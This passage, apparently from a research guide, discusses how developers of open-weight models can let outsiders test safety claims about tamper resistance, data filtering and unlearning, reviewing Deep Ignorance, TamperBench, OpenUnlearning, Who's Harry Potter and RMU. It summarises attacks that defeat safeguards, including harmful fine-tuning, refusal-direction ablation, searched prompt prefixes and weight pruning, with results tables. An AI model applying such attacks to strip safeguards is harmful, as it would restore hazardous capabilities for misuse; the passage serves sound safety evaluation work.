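Intermediate checkpoints have the same drawback, since some may predate the safeguard. But they let outsiders see when the model gained or lost some knowledge, and they help a critic judge whether the developer picked a lucky stopping point. If the published checkpoint survives an attack and the ones saved just before and after it do not, luck is the likely explanation. O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models, most with intermediate checkpoints.

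Critics can study the training code for weaknesses, apply the method to other models, and repeat the training to see how much the results vary. They can search the training data for dangerous documents that a filter missed or test questions included by accident. O'Brien and colleagues published their training data but, out of caution, withheld the documents they had filtered out. Outsiders can therefore look for what the filter missed but can't easily check what it removed by mistake. Several large developers have mentioned filtering without explaining precisely what they removed or how they judged the result, which leaves outsiders very little to test.

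The developer's own attacks belong in the release too. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that TAR was the first method "robust under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider", where red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. Readers can't tell what that evaluation covered without the data, number of steps and settings for each attack. A record of failed attacks saves critics from repeating them and shows how hard the developer tried. The *TamperBench* team tried 40 combinations of settings for each retraining attack on each model, and kept the most harmful result that left the model useful. If an attack fails after a search like that, it is much stronger evidence of robustness than a single failed run with default settings.

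Evaluation code matters because two people can mark the same answers differently. TAR's released model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the same model without TAR. *TamperBench* traced eight points of the loss to answers in the wrong format, so a more lenient marking program would have shown a smaller loss. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, even if the model would have refused to answer. Marking written answers and comparing probabilities are both defensible, but a developer and a critic who chose different methods could end up disputing the same model's score.

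Some test material is too dangerous to publish in full. Dombrowski and colleagues released 1,111 questions about biological, chemical and computer attacks, but no answers. Outsiders can use the questions to measure how often a model complies, but not to check whether what it writes is correct.

### Original weights and re-implementations

If the developer publishes only the code, a critic has to train a model with it to test the safeguard. If the critic then breaks the safeguard and reports that the method fails, the developer can reply that the critic trained the model wrongly.

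The developer's reply that the critic trained a poor copy may be true, because a small mistake in safeguard training can leave a model that looks protected but isn't. The critic's result could come from a weak method or a poor copy, and the critic can't rule out a poor copy because the only copy the developer vouches for is on the developer's own computers. The critic can train another model more carefully, but the developer can give the same reply again. If the developer releases the original weights, the reply no longer works, because the developer trained the model that failed.

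In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested re-implementations of two defences, which leaves room for argument about whether the results apply to the originals. They trained their own versions of TAR and of SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful retraining ruin the model, then altered the weights without retraining to suppress the internal signal associated with refusal. On one set of harmful requests, the share that the SEAM model answered harmfully rose from 2% to 73%, counting a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack worked. For TAR, the share rose from 5% to 26%.

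TAR's developers could reasonably object that Kuo and colleagues probably didn't train their TAR model as intended, because it was less safe than the model without TAR even before any attack. On another set of requests, it gave harmful answers 29% of the time, compared with 7% for the model without TAR. SEAM's developers could object that the team trained SEAM on TAR's dataset for consistency. The experiment therefore can't show whether the original models would have withstood the attacks.

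*TamperBench* ran both kinds of test. It attacked five defended models whose weights the defences' developers had released, and it re-implemented seven defences. TAR was in both groups. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the released TAR model's worst score after any attack was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's. In the re-implementation, TAR lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on the same base model and had no effect on two others. One figure is based on maximum scores and the other on averages, so they are not directly comparable, but both suggest a small benefit. The developers cannot blame the released model's result on someone else's bad training.

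Re-implementers often have to depart from the original recipe. *TamperBench* trained CTRL for 5 passes through the data instead of 50, because 50 made the model forget too much. For another defence, SDD, it used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) 40 times the published one, because the published rate had shown little effect. Copies of copies can differ even more from the original. TAR trains against a simulated attacker who takes 64 steps, but the version of TAR included with another defence's code trains against an attacker who takes only one.

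A critic without the original weights can still make the reply "you trained it wrongly" less plausible by first reproducing a published success. *TamperBench* did this for the defence T-Vaccine, measuring a harmfulness rate of 7% where T-Vaccine's developers had reported 15%. Since the copy worked at least as well as the original on that test, its later failures are harder to blame on the training. When *TamperBench*'s version of another defence, RSN-Tune, showed no benefit, the team ran the RSN-Tune developers' own code and found no benefit there either.

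Tests of the original weights and tests of re-implementations support different conclusions. Breaking the original weights refutes the claim about that file, but the method might still work if the developer had an unlucky training run or made a fixable mistake. Breaking several careful re-implementations suggests that the method is unreliable when other people apply it, which matters more to anyone thinking of using it. Likewise, a safeguard that survives attacks on the original file is evidence about that file, while one that survives after outsiders re-implement it on other models is evidence that the method works for other people and on other models.

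Even if the original weights are released, the developer can still dispute a critic's result by arguing that the attack exceeded the budget or that the critic marked the answers wrongly. The release therefore also needs to include the threat model and the evaluation code.

### OpenUnlearning and its checkpoints

A large public collection of checkpoints lets researchers evaluate the tests as well as the models. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) released more than 450 checkpoints, along with shared code for unlearning and evaluation. Its experiments use TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors are invented, a model can contain the facts about them only if someone trained it on those facts.

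The team trained 30 models with the facts chosen for forgetting and 30 without them, to check whether a measure of forgetting separates the two groups. One common measure counts how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one. When one model is picked at random from each group, this measure scores the model that learned the facts higher about 79% of the time. Another measure, which compares the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, does so about 95% of the time. A developer who reports only shared words has therefore picked a fairly weak test.

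Dorna and colleagues also analysed roughly 400 models treated with eight unlearning methods. In their overall ranking, SimNPO came first with a score of 0.53 and RMU second with 0.52, but they warn that other ways of combining the scores give very different orders. Readers who prefer another formula can apply it to the same checkpoints without training any models.

The collection's checkpoints are still re-implementations. The team fitted every method into one codebase and tried 27 combinations of settings for each. Some of the methods came from other tests. Li and colleagues, for example, introduced RMU only for WMDP. NPO already had a different formulation in each of two benchmarks. Breaking the collection's RMU checkpoints would be evidence against RMU as the team trained it, but it would not refute what Li and colleagues claimed about their own models.

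### Choosing who may test, and on what terms

An open download attracts the most critics, since they need no permission and can stay anonymous. It also serves attackers equally well.

Registration records who took the files and may discourage casual misuse. Researchers have to apply for the 24,453 biology papers that accompany WMDP, for example, and O'Brien and colleagues used them to build their filters. How much registration reduces outside scrutiny depends on how the developer handles applications. A slow process puts off people who would have spent a weekend on an attack, and a developer who approves each request can turn away the most hostile critics. Publishing the criteria, answering within a fixed time and claiming no control over the results would remove most of this problem. But registration offers little protection once one user passes on a copy.

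Licence terms can hinder testing more than registration does. A ban on circumventing safeguards also forbids testing them with tampering attacks, and it is likely to deter university researchers but not criminals. The licence should explicitly allow people to modify the weights, attack them and publish what they find without approval. The developer can reasonably forbid them to distribute a successfully attacked copy of a dangerous model, though other testers would then have to repeat the attack to check the result. Dorna and colleagues released their framework under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and republish it as long as they keep the copyright notice. Developers who start from another company's model should also check its licence, because its terms may carry over to altered versions.

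Choosing a small or weak model limits the harm without restricting access. O'Brien and colleagues point out that their models are weaker than existing open ones. Small models are also quick to test. Dorna and colleagues report that an experiment on their one-billion-weight model takes 15 minutes.

A small model can give a misleading picture of a large one. Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied each model's accuracy on WMDP by the share of hazardous requests it complied with, before and after they removed its safeguards. The difference between the two scores grew with model size in both families they tested, which ranged from half a billion to 405 billion weights. In experiments by Kuo and colleagues, one attack succeeded on 73% of requests against SEAM's eight-billion-weight version but only 38% against the one-billion-weight version. Releasing several sizes at least lets outsiders look for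 a trend. Testing with invented facts, like those in TOFU, removes almost all the danger, but a model may store facts learned in a short burst of fine-tuning differently from knowledge absorbed over a long training run.

### Keeping versions apart

Developers sometimes have good reasons to replace a checkpoint, as the TAR team did after finding a fault in its training data. But the replacement is a different model, even under the same name, so the results of attacks on the old version neither refute nor support a claim about the new one. If a developer releases a new checkpoint after every successful attack, the current model will always be unbroken, but hardly anyone will have attacked it.

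The developer should give each version its own number, date and file hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file), and explain what changed. Anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash to confirm that it matches. Testers should report the hash with their results because altered copies are common. People often compress weights to save memory, and Dorna and colleagues cite work in which compression alone reversed a finding that a model had unlearned its target material. A test on a compressed copy may be useful, but testers should tell readers that the copy was compressed.

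Old model versions should stay available so that others can repeat the earlier tests. Withdrawing a broken model does little to stop attackers who already have it. Code needs version numbers as well. Dorna and colleagues have added unlearning methods, measures and a benchmark to OpenUnlearning since they first published the framework in March 2025, so a result from it is ambiguous without a date or version.

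### A checklist for a release

A developer who wants outsiders to test a claim should publish:

- the claim, with its threat model, attack budget and failure threshold
- the exact treated checkpoint, with its hash and version history
- the model before treatment and a matched baseline, unless they are too dangerous to release
- intermediate checkpoints, on the same condition
- the training code, and as much of the training data as is safe
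- the settings and results of every attack the developer tried, including the failures
- the evaluation code and the exact version of each test
- a licence that allows attacks and the publication of results.

If a release doesn't let outsiders properly test its safety claim, a reader can usually spot the gaps before running anything. There may be no baseline to show what the safeguard changed, or the attacks may be listed without their settings. The published model may differ from the one in the paper, or the licence may forbid removing safeguards. Sometimes developers publish the weights without the safety evidence. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, Meta reported testing its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but published neither the methods nor the results. Outsiders could run their own tests on those models but had no published results to compare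 with theirs.

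## Testing whether filtered knowledge is absent

A low score on a filtered subject is weak evidence that filtering kept a model from learning it, because a poorly trained model scores low on everything. O'Brien and colleagues tested several models on the 868 WMDP biology questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. Their most heavily filtered model got 35% right, the matched baseline trained on unfiltered data got 43%, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is of similar size, got 65%. The filter therefore accounts for about 8 points of the gap between the filtered model and Llama, and the rest probably reflects Llama's longer training and better tuning.

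### Comparing with a model that never saw the facts

Retraining tests need a comparison too. Biology papers teach biology, so training on them tends to raise a model's score whether or not it knew the subject before. The tester has to know how fast the score would rise in a model that certainly never saw the facts. Let *T*(*M*) be the amount of text a model *M* needs to reach a chosen score, and let *N* be a model that never saw the facts but is otherwise like *M*. The useful figure is the ratio

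*r* = *T*(*M*) / *T*(*N*).

If *M* learned nothing about the subject, *r* should be close to 1. If *r* is well below 1, *M* probably kept something that makes relearning easier.

A ratio far above 1 shows only that something is hindering relearning, not that the model is even more ignorant of the filtered material. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) give an example in *DETER*. They trained models of up to one billion weights on educational web text after removing the most medical documents, which made up a fifth of it. They then measured how much further training on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as a matched unfiltered model. The largest filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens. A second version was also trained on some of the removed documents, but with the updates reversed, so that each one made the model worse at predicting medical text. It needed 2.09 million tokens,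 a ratio of about 20. This version had more contact with the removed documents than the filtered model did, so its slow relearning can't be a sign that it was never trained on them.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a very small language model that sorts news articles by topic. After unlearning two topics, the model took about 252 steps to relearn them, while a version that had never trained on the sorting task took about 75 to learn them. The two versions were not well matched, because the one that had never trained on the task was far worse at the topics the unlearned model was supposed to keep.

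The same paper gives a mathematical example of the opposite problem, in which a model starts with no information about the answer and learns it in one step. The model has one adjustable number, *a*. Its input *X* is either +1 or −1, the correct answer is *X*, and its output is *aX*. When *a* is 0, the output is always 0, so it carries no information about the answer. The error is ½(*a* − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at *a* = 0, so one training step of size 1 moves *a* from 0 to 1 and makes every answer correct. The model learns this quickly because the input already contains the answer. A language model trained on a lot of ordinary biology may be in a similar but less extreme position, so fast learning does not by itself prove that the filtered knowledge was already in the weights.

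*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* proposes a test to distinguish recovering removed knowledge from learning it anew. The tester trains the model on some of the removed facts and then asks about others. If the facts are independent, a rise in accuracy on the others means the model still had that knowledge. Independence is hard to guarantee in biology, where one finding often helps to explain another. O'Brien and colleagues used similar reasoning when they retrained their models on general Wikipedia text.

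### The Deep Ignorance filter and models

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues, most of them from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, published what was then the largest open test of this kind of filtering. Their filter has two stages. For the first, they had a language model extract scientific terms that rarely occur in general text from 15,231 of the biology papers that accompany WMDP. They then dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178. Documents that contain at least two of these terms go on to the second stage. About 92% of the web documents did not need it.

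The second stage is a classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate whether a text contains proxy knowledge. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so another model rewrote many of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same content in other forms. The filter removed any document that scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. This threshold was very low because the researchers preferred losing harmless text to missing dangerous text. Building and running the whole filter added less than 1% to the computation needed to train a model.

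Each model has 6.9 billion weights. It trained first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on a final 50 billion tokens, half of them more web text and the rest mainly academic writing and examples of instructions and answers. The researchers' strong filter uses only the blocklist and removed 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the final one. Their weak filter is the same in the first phase but uses both filtering stages in the final one, where it removed 4.96%.

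The table gives the scores before any attack. Guessing would score 25% on either biology test, and the last column averages four general tests.

| First-phase filter | Final-phase filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, completion | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| blocklist | blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| blocklist | both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
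| both stages | both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| both stages | blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filtered models scored close to chance in the completion format, and none lost much general ability.

The 18 released models include the baseline, filtered versions, and versions with circuit breaking added, so outsiders can test each defence alone or both together. EleutherAI's page for the baseline model, *Deep Ignorance Unfiltered*, lists 101 checkpoints for each model from the first phase and 11 for each finished model.

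The team withheld the removed documents, which denied attackers a ready-made set of training texts. This protection is limited because the web collection and the filtering code are both public, so a determined person could try to recreate much of the set.

### How closely the models match

A filter leaves less text to train on. If the developer stops when the text runs out, the filtered model gets less training than the baseline, which may explain some of its ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues gave every model the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones went through their data slightly more than once. If the removed documents were of average length, a model with the strong filter reread about 9% of the remaining web text. The rereading probably had little effect on its knowledge of biology, but it is a difference from the baseline other than the removed text.

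The text that replaces filtered documents can affect test results. For the weak filter, the team replaced the documents removed from the final phase with others that contained blocked terms but that the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of science about the same. The filtered model may therefore have been trained on more science closely related to the filtered subject than it would have been otherwise, which could raise its biology score or make the subject easier to learn later.

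Small differences may also be due to chance, because training the same model twice gives slightly different results. The team had a computing contract of $476,000 for all its main training runs and did not report repeating any of them. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the model with the weak filter scored 54% and the baseline 47%. Removing virology papers probably didn't cause that improvement, so gaps of several points can have other causes. The biology gaps are more convincing. They range from 6 to 9 points on multiple choice and from 10 to 12 on completion, and they appear in all four filtered models, although some of these models share the same first phase of training.

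The team also tested whether the filtered model scored lower only because the filter had removed exam-like text and left it bad at taking tests. They trained the baseline and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions screened with the blocklist. Both models' biology scores rose by about two points, so lack of practice explains little of the difference.

Gaps in the filter are harder to measure. The blocklist caught 98% of the proxy documents in a test set, but those documents came mainly from the same collection as the papers that supplied its terms. Documents from other sources may describe the same knowledge in different words. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) illustrates the problem with a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. The researchers gave each article a single subject label, so a filter that removes only the articles labelled as biology leaves the biology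 in articles about chemistry, medicine and the environment. Their stronger filter also removes articles on those subjects, but it loses much more harmless text as a result.

The Deep Ignorance blocklist has the same drawback. Its terms include Taq DNA polymerase, an enzyme that laboratories everywhere use to copy DNA. When the team raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, the two-stage filter removed only 0.94% of the web documents, compared with 8.42% for the blocklist alone. If the classifier is roughly right, about eight out of nine documents that the blocklist removed were harmless. So a filtered model may be slow to learn the forbidden facts partly because it lacks ordinary background in biology, not just because those facts were removed. A developer who only wants to slow attackers down may not mind. The team released the model with the 0.5 threshold but did not include it in the main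 experiments. Outsiders could use it to measure how much of the effect remains with a narrower filter.

The filter's training examples, the test questions and the text used in the attack all come from the WMDP project. This overlap helps the filter, which looks for the kind of paper the questions are based on, but it also helps the attacker, who trains the models on those papers. Testing the models on new questions about similar dangers, written from other sources, would show whether they lack knowledge of the subject or mainly of one collection of papers.

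### Attacks on the filtered models

In their main attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on the proxy papers in two passes. In two of the four runs they adjusted every weight, and in the other two they trained a small set of added weights. The full attack lasted 10,000 steps, compared with 3,000 for the longest attack they found in ten earlier studies. It covered 305 million tokens, about 0.06% as many as in the original training. They conclude that the filtered models resisted for the full length of the attack, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

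That figure is thousands of times larger than the 0.10 million tokens that undid filtering in the experiment by Glarou and Jaggi, but neither result refutes the other because the experiments differed in several ways. Glarou and Jaggi counted the filter as beaten once the model could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model, and some of that improvement may come from learning how such papers are written. In Deep Ignorance, the attacker has to get the model to answer specific questions. Glarou and Jaggi also filtered out a much broader subject, medicine, and their models were smaller and had far less training.

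Filtering does better than unlearning on the stricter measure as well. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also trained models on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered baseline. Filtered models needed much more of this training than models treated with RMU, an unlearning method. The difference grew with model size, reaching about ten times as much training for a model with 1.8 billion weights.

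O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the activations, adjusting them until the model answered 32 sample questions correctly. This worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice test but not in the completion format. They suspect the attack taught the model tricks for choosing between options. This is plausible because real knowledge of the answers should have helped in both formats, but they did not test the explanation separately. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to this attack. It also made them more resistant to prompts that began with 16 solved questions, which had worked better on the filtered models than on models protected by circuit breaking.

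To measure how well a filtered model can use information in its prompt, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. With the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered models and the baseline did well. Models with circuit breaking did poorly, even though the abstract contained the answer. This protection also failed once an attacker fine-tuned the model on the papers.

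The team defends filtering by arguing that a person who can find the right passage could often read it without the model's help. This is a fair point when the abstract answers the question outright. It is weaker when the person can find the passage but can't understand it, because people use language models to explain difficult text.

The team also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology. Claude rewrote the proxy papers in two ways, one with errors that a layperson would not notice and one with obvious nonsense, and the team mixed the rewritten papers into the final training phase. They expected the false facts to interfere with the true ones, but the added text often raised the biology scores, perhaps because familiarity with the vocabulary helped the models guess. The team released both models, so other researchers can look for the cause.

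### Facts and propensities

Filtering has worked less well against bad behaviour. Maini and colleagues released a model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful material, along with an unfiltered baseline. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned versions of both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, for 1,218 steps. They then gave the models 250 new requests and had GPT-4o grade the answers for compliance and correctness. The filtered models were only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered ones. They were much easier to break with prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. Circuit breaking protected both the filtered and unfiltered models.

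*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports a similar weakness in SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, which is apparently from the same project. The model gave many more harmful answers after attacks that required no training.

To explain the difference, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way. A model can learn a precise scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it or from facts that imply it, so removing those documents should keep the model from learning it. Toxic language and willingness to help with a crime need no rare information, so a model that already knows how people talk and what helping means can pick them up from a few examples. Maini and colleagues had suggested that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it, which O'Brien and colleagues think may be true of propensities but not of facts.

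The hypothesis fits the results, but the two sets of models differ in more than what their developers filtered out. The models from Maini and colleagues are about a quarter of the size and had been trained to follow instructions. The team also measured their failures by grading written answers rather than counting correct choices. Any of these differences could have contributed to the results. A better test would filter the same training data once for a body of facts and once for a type of behaviour, then train models of one size on each version. Finding that the two filters were equally durable would count against the hypothesis.

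Some behaviour falls between the categories. Helping with fraud, for example, may take very little specialised knowledge but some skill in planning. If the hypothesis is right, filtering should protect against such help only to the extent that the model lacks facts the fraud requires.

### Outside tests of the checkpoints

Few outsiders seem to have published attacks on the Deep Ignorance checkpoints by late 2026. Rosati and colleagues did so in October 2026, using the baseline and the model with the strong filter. They wanted to know whether the filtered model's resistance depended on how its weights happened to be scaled, because rescaling some weights and compensating in others can change how fast later training moves a model without changing any of its answers.

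The researchers trained the filtered model and the baseline on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions for 293 steps and tested them on the remaining 100, repeating each attack three times. With the original weights, the filtered model ended at 45.3% on the unseen questions and the baseline at 60.0%. When the researchers rescaled the filtered model before the attack, it reached 54.0% on the unseen questions and 69.3% on the questions it had trained on, where the baseline scored 68.9%. They also rescaled the baseline in a way that slowed its learning. It then ended at 42.7% on the unseen questions, below the filtered model, although it had been trained on all the documents that the filter removed.

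In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the original tamper-resistance results "simply artifacts" of how the weights are written. Later they limit the conclusion to their own runs and budget, which is closer to what they found. They rescaled the filtered model to make it learn faster, but it still scored six points below the baseline on unseen questions. They did not report rescaling the baseline too, so they did not compare the two models under equally good attacks. Their test also kept questions that can be answered using shortcuts, so some of the gains may come from learning those shortcuts rather than the subject.

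The experiment shows that attacking the weights as published can underestimate what a slightly more careful attacker would achieve with almost no extra effort. Future testers should try such changes to the weights on both models and compare the best results. The finding weakens the claim that a model that never learned the subject must be slow to teach, but it is not evidence against the claim that this model never learned it.

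### Hubble and smaller differences between models

With the strong filter, the filtered model's data differs from the baseline's by about one document in twelve. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) made pairs of models whose data differ much less, by adding text to one model's data instead of removing it. Their standard models train on ordinary web text. The perturbed models train on the same text in almost the same order, with book passages, biographies, conversations and test questions inserted between documents. The additions make up 0.08% of the smaller collection, which has 100 billion tokens, and 0.016% of the larger, which has 500 billion.

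The eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (one billion and eight billion weights), the two collections, and the standard and perturbed versions. The team first removed 7,540 web documents that matched the material they planned to insert, so that the standard models would not be trained on it by accident.

The team also chose at random how many times each inserted text would appear, from zero to 256. The texts that appear zero times come from the same sources as the others and should be about as hard to learn. A tester can therefore compare how fast the model relearns texts it was trained on with how fast it learns new ones, without needing a second model for *N*.

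The different counts can also show how sensitive a test is. If a test detects a biography that appeared 256 times but misses one that appeared once, a negative result would not rule out the occasional document that a filter missed. Wei and colleagues found that a password seen once leaves a stronger trace in a model trained on less text. They also trained six more models with the insertions at different points and found that a model can forget material that appears early and never returns. A dangerous document that the filter misses may therefore matter more if it comes late in training, which is a reason to filter the final phase more carefully.

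Because the inserted material is harmless, the team could publish all of it, along with the models and code. But the suite is less like the real problem. Each biography made from a template contains a handful of separate facts, whereas scientific knowledge is connected, so a model can sometimes work out a missing part from the rest. Hubble is therefore better suited to checking whether a test for absent knowledge works than to showing that a filter for biology works.

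### Filtered models of DNA and proteins

Some models train on biological sequences instead of text. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include plants, animals and people. Its developers could filter by species, which is much easier than judging whether a web page contains dangerous knowledge.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested how well the exclusion holds in the seven-billion-weight version of Evo 2. The researchers fine-tuned the model on sequences from the excluded viruses and examined how far the training carried over to other viral sequences. Before and after fine-tuning, they also tested whether the model could predict the effects of mutations and how dangerous a virus is. These tests used probes, which are simple programs trained to read a property from a model's activations.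 If a probe succeeds before fine-tuning, the model has already learned something relevant from the sequences its developers left in.

Comparing a filtered model before and after fine-tuning measures what the attack adds, but not how much the filter removed. Measuring the filter's effect requires a model of the same size trained with the viral data included. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for protein models as each filtered model is fine-tuned on viral data.

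The researchers also repeat the comparison without retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In one test, retroviruses made up 926 of the 1,461 sequences from viruses that infect humans, enough for the family to dominate the result. Retroviruses also copy their genes into their hosts' DNA, and animals still carry DNA from ancient infections. A developer could therefore remove every entry labelled as a virus and still leave related sequences in the training data, listed under the animals that carry them.

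## Testing whether unlearned knowledge is gone

Unlike a filtered model, which should never have learned the forbidden subject, an unlearned model learned it first. The developer then trained the model further to try to remove that knowledge, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed to start over. Outsiders have to find out whether this further training erased the knowledge or only suppressed it.

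### Who's Harry Potter

The first well-known case came from Microsoft in October 2023, when Eldan and Russinovich (2023) announced in *Who's Harry Potter?* that they had made Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat forget the Harry Potter novels. This took about one hour of processor time, compared with the more than 184,000 hours Meta had used to train the model. They were concerned mainly with copyright.

To make a model unlearn the novels, Eldan and Russinovich trained it to predict a plausible alternative to each word, one that a model trained without the books might have predicted. A more obvious method is to penalise the model whenever it correctly predicts the next word, but most of those predictions depend on ordinary English. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", the penalty mostly damages the model's ability to handle "my name is".

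They found the alternatives in two ways. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 names and expressions peculiar to the books and suggested generic replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". The original model then predicted the next words of the rewritten text. The researchers also trained a copy of the model further on the books. If the copy gives a word a higher score than the original model does, the word is probably specific to the books, so they lowered its score:

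*g* = *b* − 5 × max(0, *r* − *b*)

Here *b* is the original model's score for a word in the rewritten text, *r* is the copy's score for it in the real text, and *g* is the adjusted score. Suppose that after "Harry Potter studies", the word "magic" has *b* = 4 and *r* = 5, while "art" has *b* = 3 and *r* = 2. The adjusted scores are −1 for "magic" and 3 for "art", so "art" becomes the target, the word the model should learn to predict. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the books with targets chosen this way.

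"Who's Harry Potter?" tested whether a model had unlearned the Harry Potter books by using a familiarity score based on how it completed 300 prompts about them. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while scores on seven general tests fell by less than three percentage points. The researchers found a few leaks, such as the model still listing Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. They also acknowledged that their prompts might miss knowledge that an attacker could extract, so they published the weights and invited others to look for it.

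*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports eight tests of the published model. The model did fairly well on the developers' familiarity measure. It scored 77% below Llama, and it still scored lower when the team translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian or used jailbreaks. But a completion scores high only if it uses words peculiar to the books, and the developers had trained the model to avoid those words. On trivia questions, the model did nearly as well as Llama when there were two options, and better than Llama when the question needed a short answer. On the easy questions, the team could also use probes to extract the right answer from the model's activations as accurately as from Llama's.

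The retraining test is weaker evidence. After the team trained the treated model on 8,000 sentences from the first three novels, its familiarity score came close to the original model's. But those sentences contain the names and events covered by the prompts, so the model may have relearned some of them during this training.

Other outsiders found similar gaps. In *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues altered the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. The model had named Harry's best friends as Sarah and Tom, but under this attack it named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) drew basic facts from the model by asking in Russian, though these were mostly encyclopedia-level facts of the kind the developers had conceded might remain.

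Eldan and Russinovich claimed to have erased the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter content. The trivia results refute the claim about recall. The claim about generation held up better, and the method might still be useful to a developer who only wants a model to stop imitating the novels. Stopping imitation would not be enough for knowledge of weapons, because a correct answer in plain words is as harmful as one in the original author's words.

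### How RMU works

Li and colleagues addressed that harder problem in March 2024 with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which they introduced together with the WMDP questions. RMU targets the model's activations rather than its choice of words.

The developer needs two collections of text, one hazardous and one ordinary, and picks a layer of the network fairly early in its processing. Before training starts, a random choice fixes one direction in the space of that layer's activations. The training then pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a distant point in that direction, and holds the activations for ordinary text where they were. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, give the loss, the quantity that training reduces, in a form equivalent to this:

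*L* = mean over hazardous text of ‖*M*(*t*) − *c***u**‖² + *α* × mean over ordinary text of ‖*M*(*t*) − *M*₀(*t*)‖²

- *M*(*t*) is the list of activations that the model being trained produces for token *t*, and *M*₀(*t*) is the original model's list.
- **u** is the fixed random direction, and *c* sets how far along it to push.
- *α* sets how much the developer cares about preserving ordinary text.
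- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers.

Suppose each list has only two numbers, **u** is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token with activations (2, 5) adds 4² + 3² = 25 to the loss, and training reduces this by moving the activations towards (6, 8). An ordinary token that has drifted from (3, 1) to (3, 2) adds *α* × 1² = *α*, so training moves it back towards (3, 1). On hazardous text, the later layers then receive noise instead of the meaningful activations they were trained on, and the model writes gibberish.

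In an early edition of the paper, Li and colleagues call the method CUT and choose the direction differently, by subtracting the activations for a prompt that calls the model an expert in a subject from those for a prompt that calls it a novice. They report that they needed to adjust only three layers. They also found that Wikipedia text worked better than biology papers as the ordinary collection, because related papers could reteach the model the removed knowledge.

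The researchers released the data, the code and the models that had undergone unlearning. Besides low test scores, they reported results from probes trained on half the questions and tested on the other half. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance. The researchers took this to mean that unlearning had done more than superficially hide the knowledge. They did not claim that the method resisted retraining.

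### What outsiders recovered

Łucki and colleagues attacked the public RMU checkpoint, which the Center for AI Safety had made from the model Zephyr-7B. For comparison, they trained two more versions of Zephyr. One used NPO, an unlearning method that lowers the probability of chosen answers while a second term preserves ordinary ones. The other used DPO, a common safety training method, to teach the model to prefer refusals to correct answers on hazardous subjects. Refusal training is not expected to remove knowledge, so an unlearning method that resists attacks no better than DPO has probably not removed much either.

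Untreated Zephyr answered 64.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The table gives the treated models' scores, in per cent.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| reading answers from inner layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| adding a prompt prefix found by automated search | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
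| removing one direction per layer from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| retraining on 5 hazardous samples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| retraining on 10 harmless samples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

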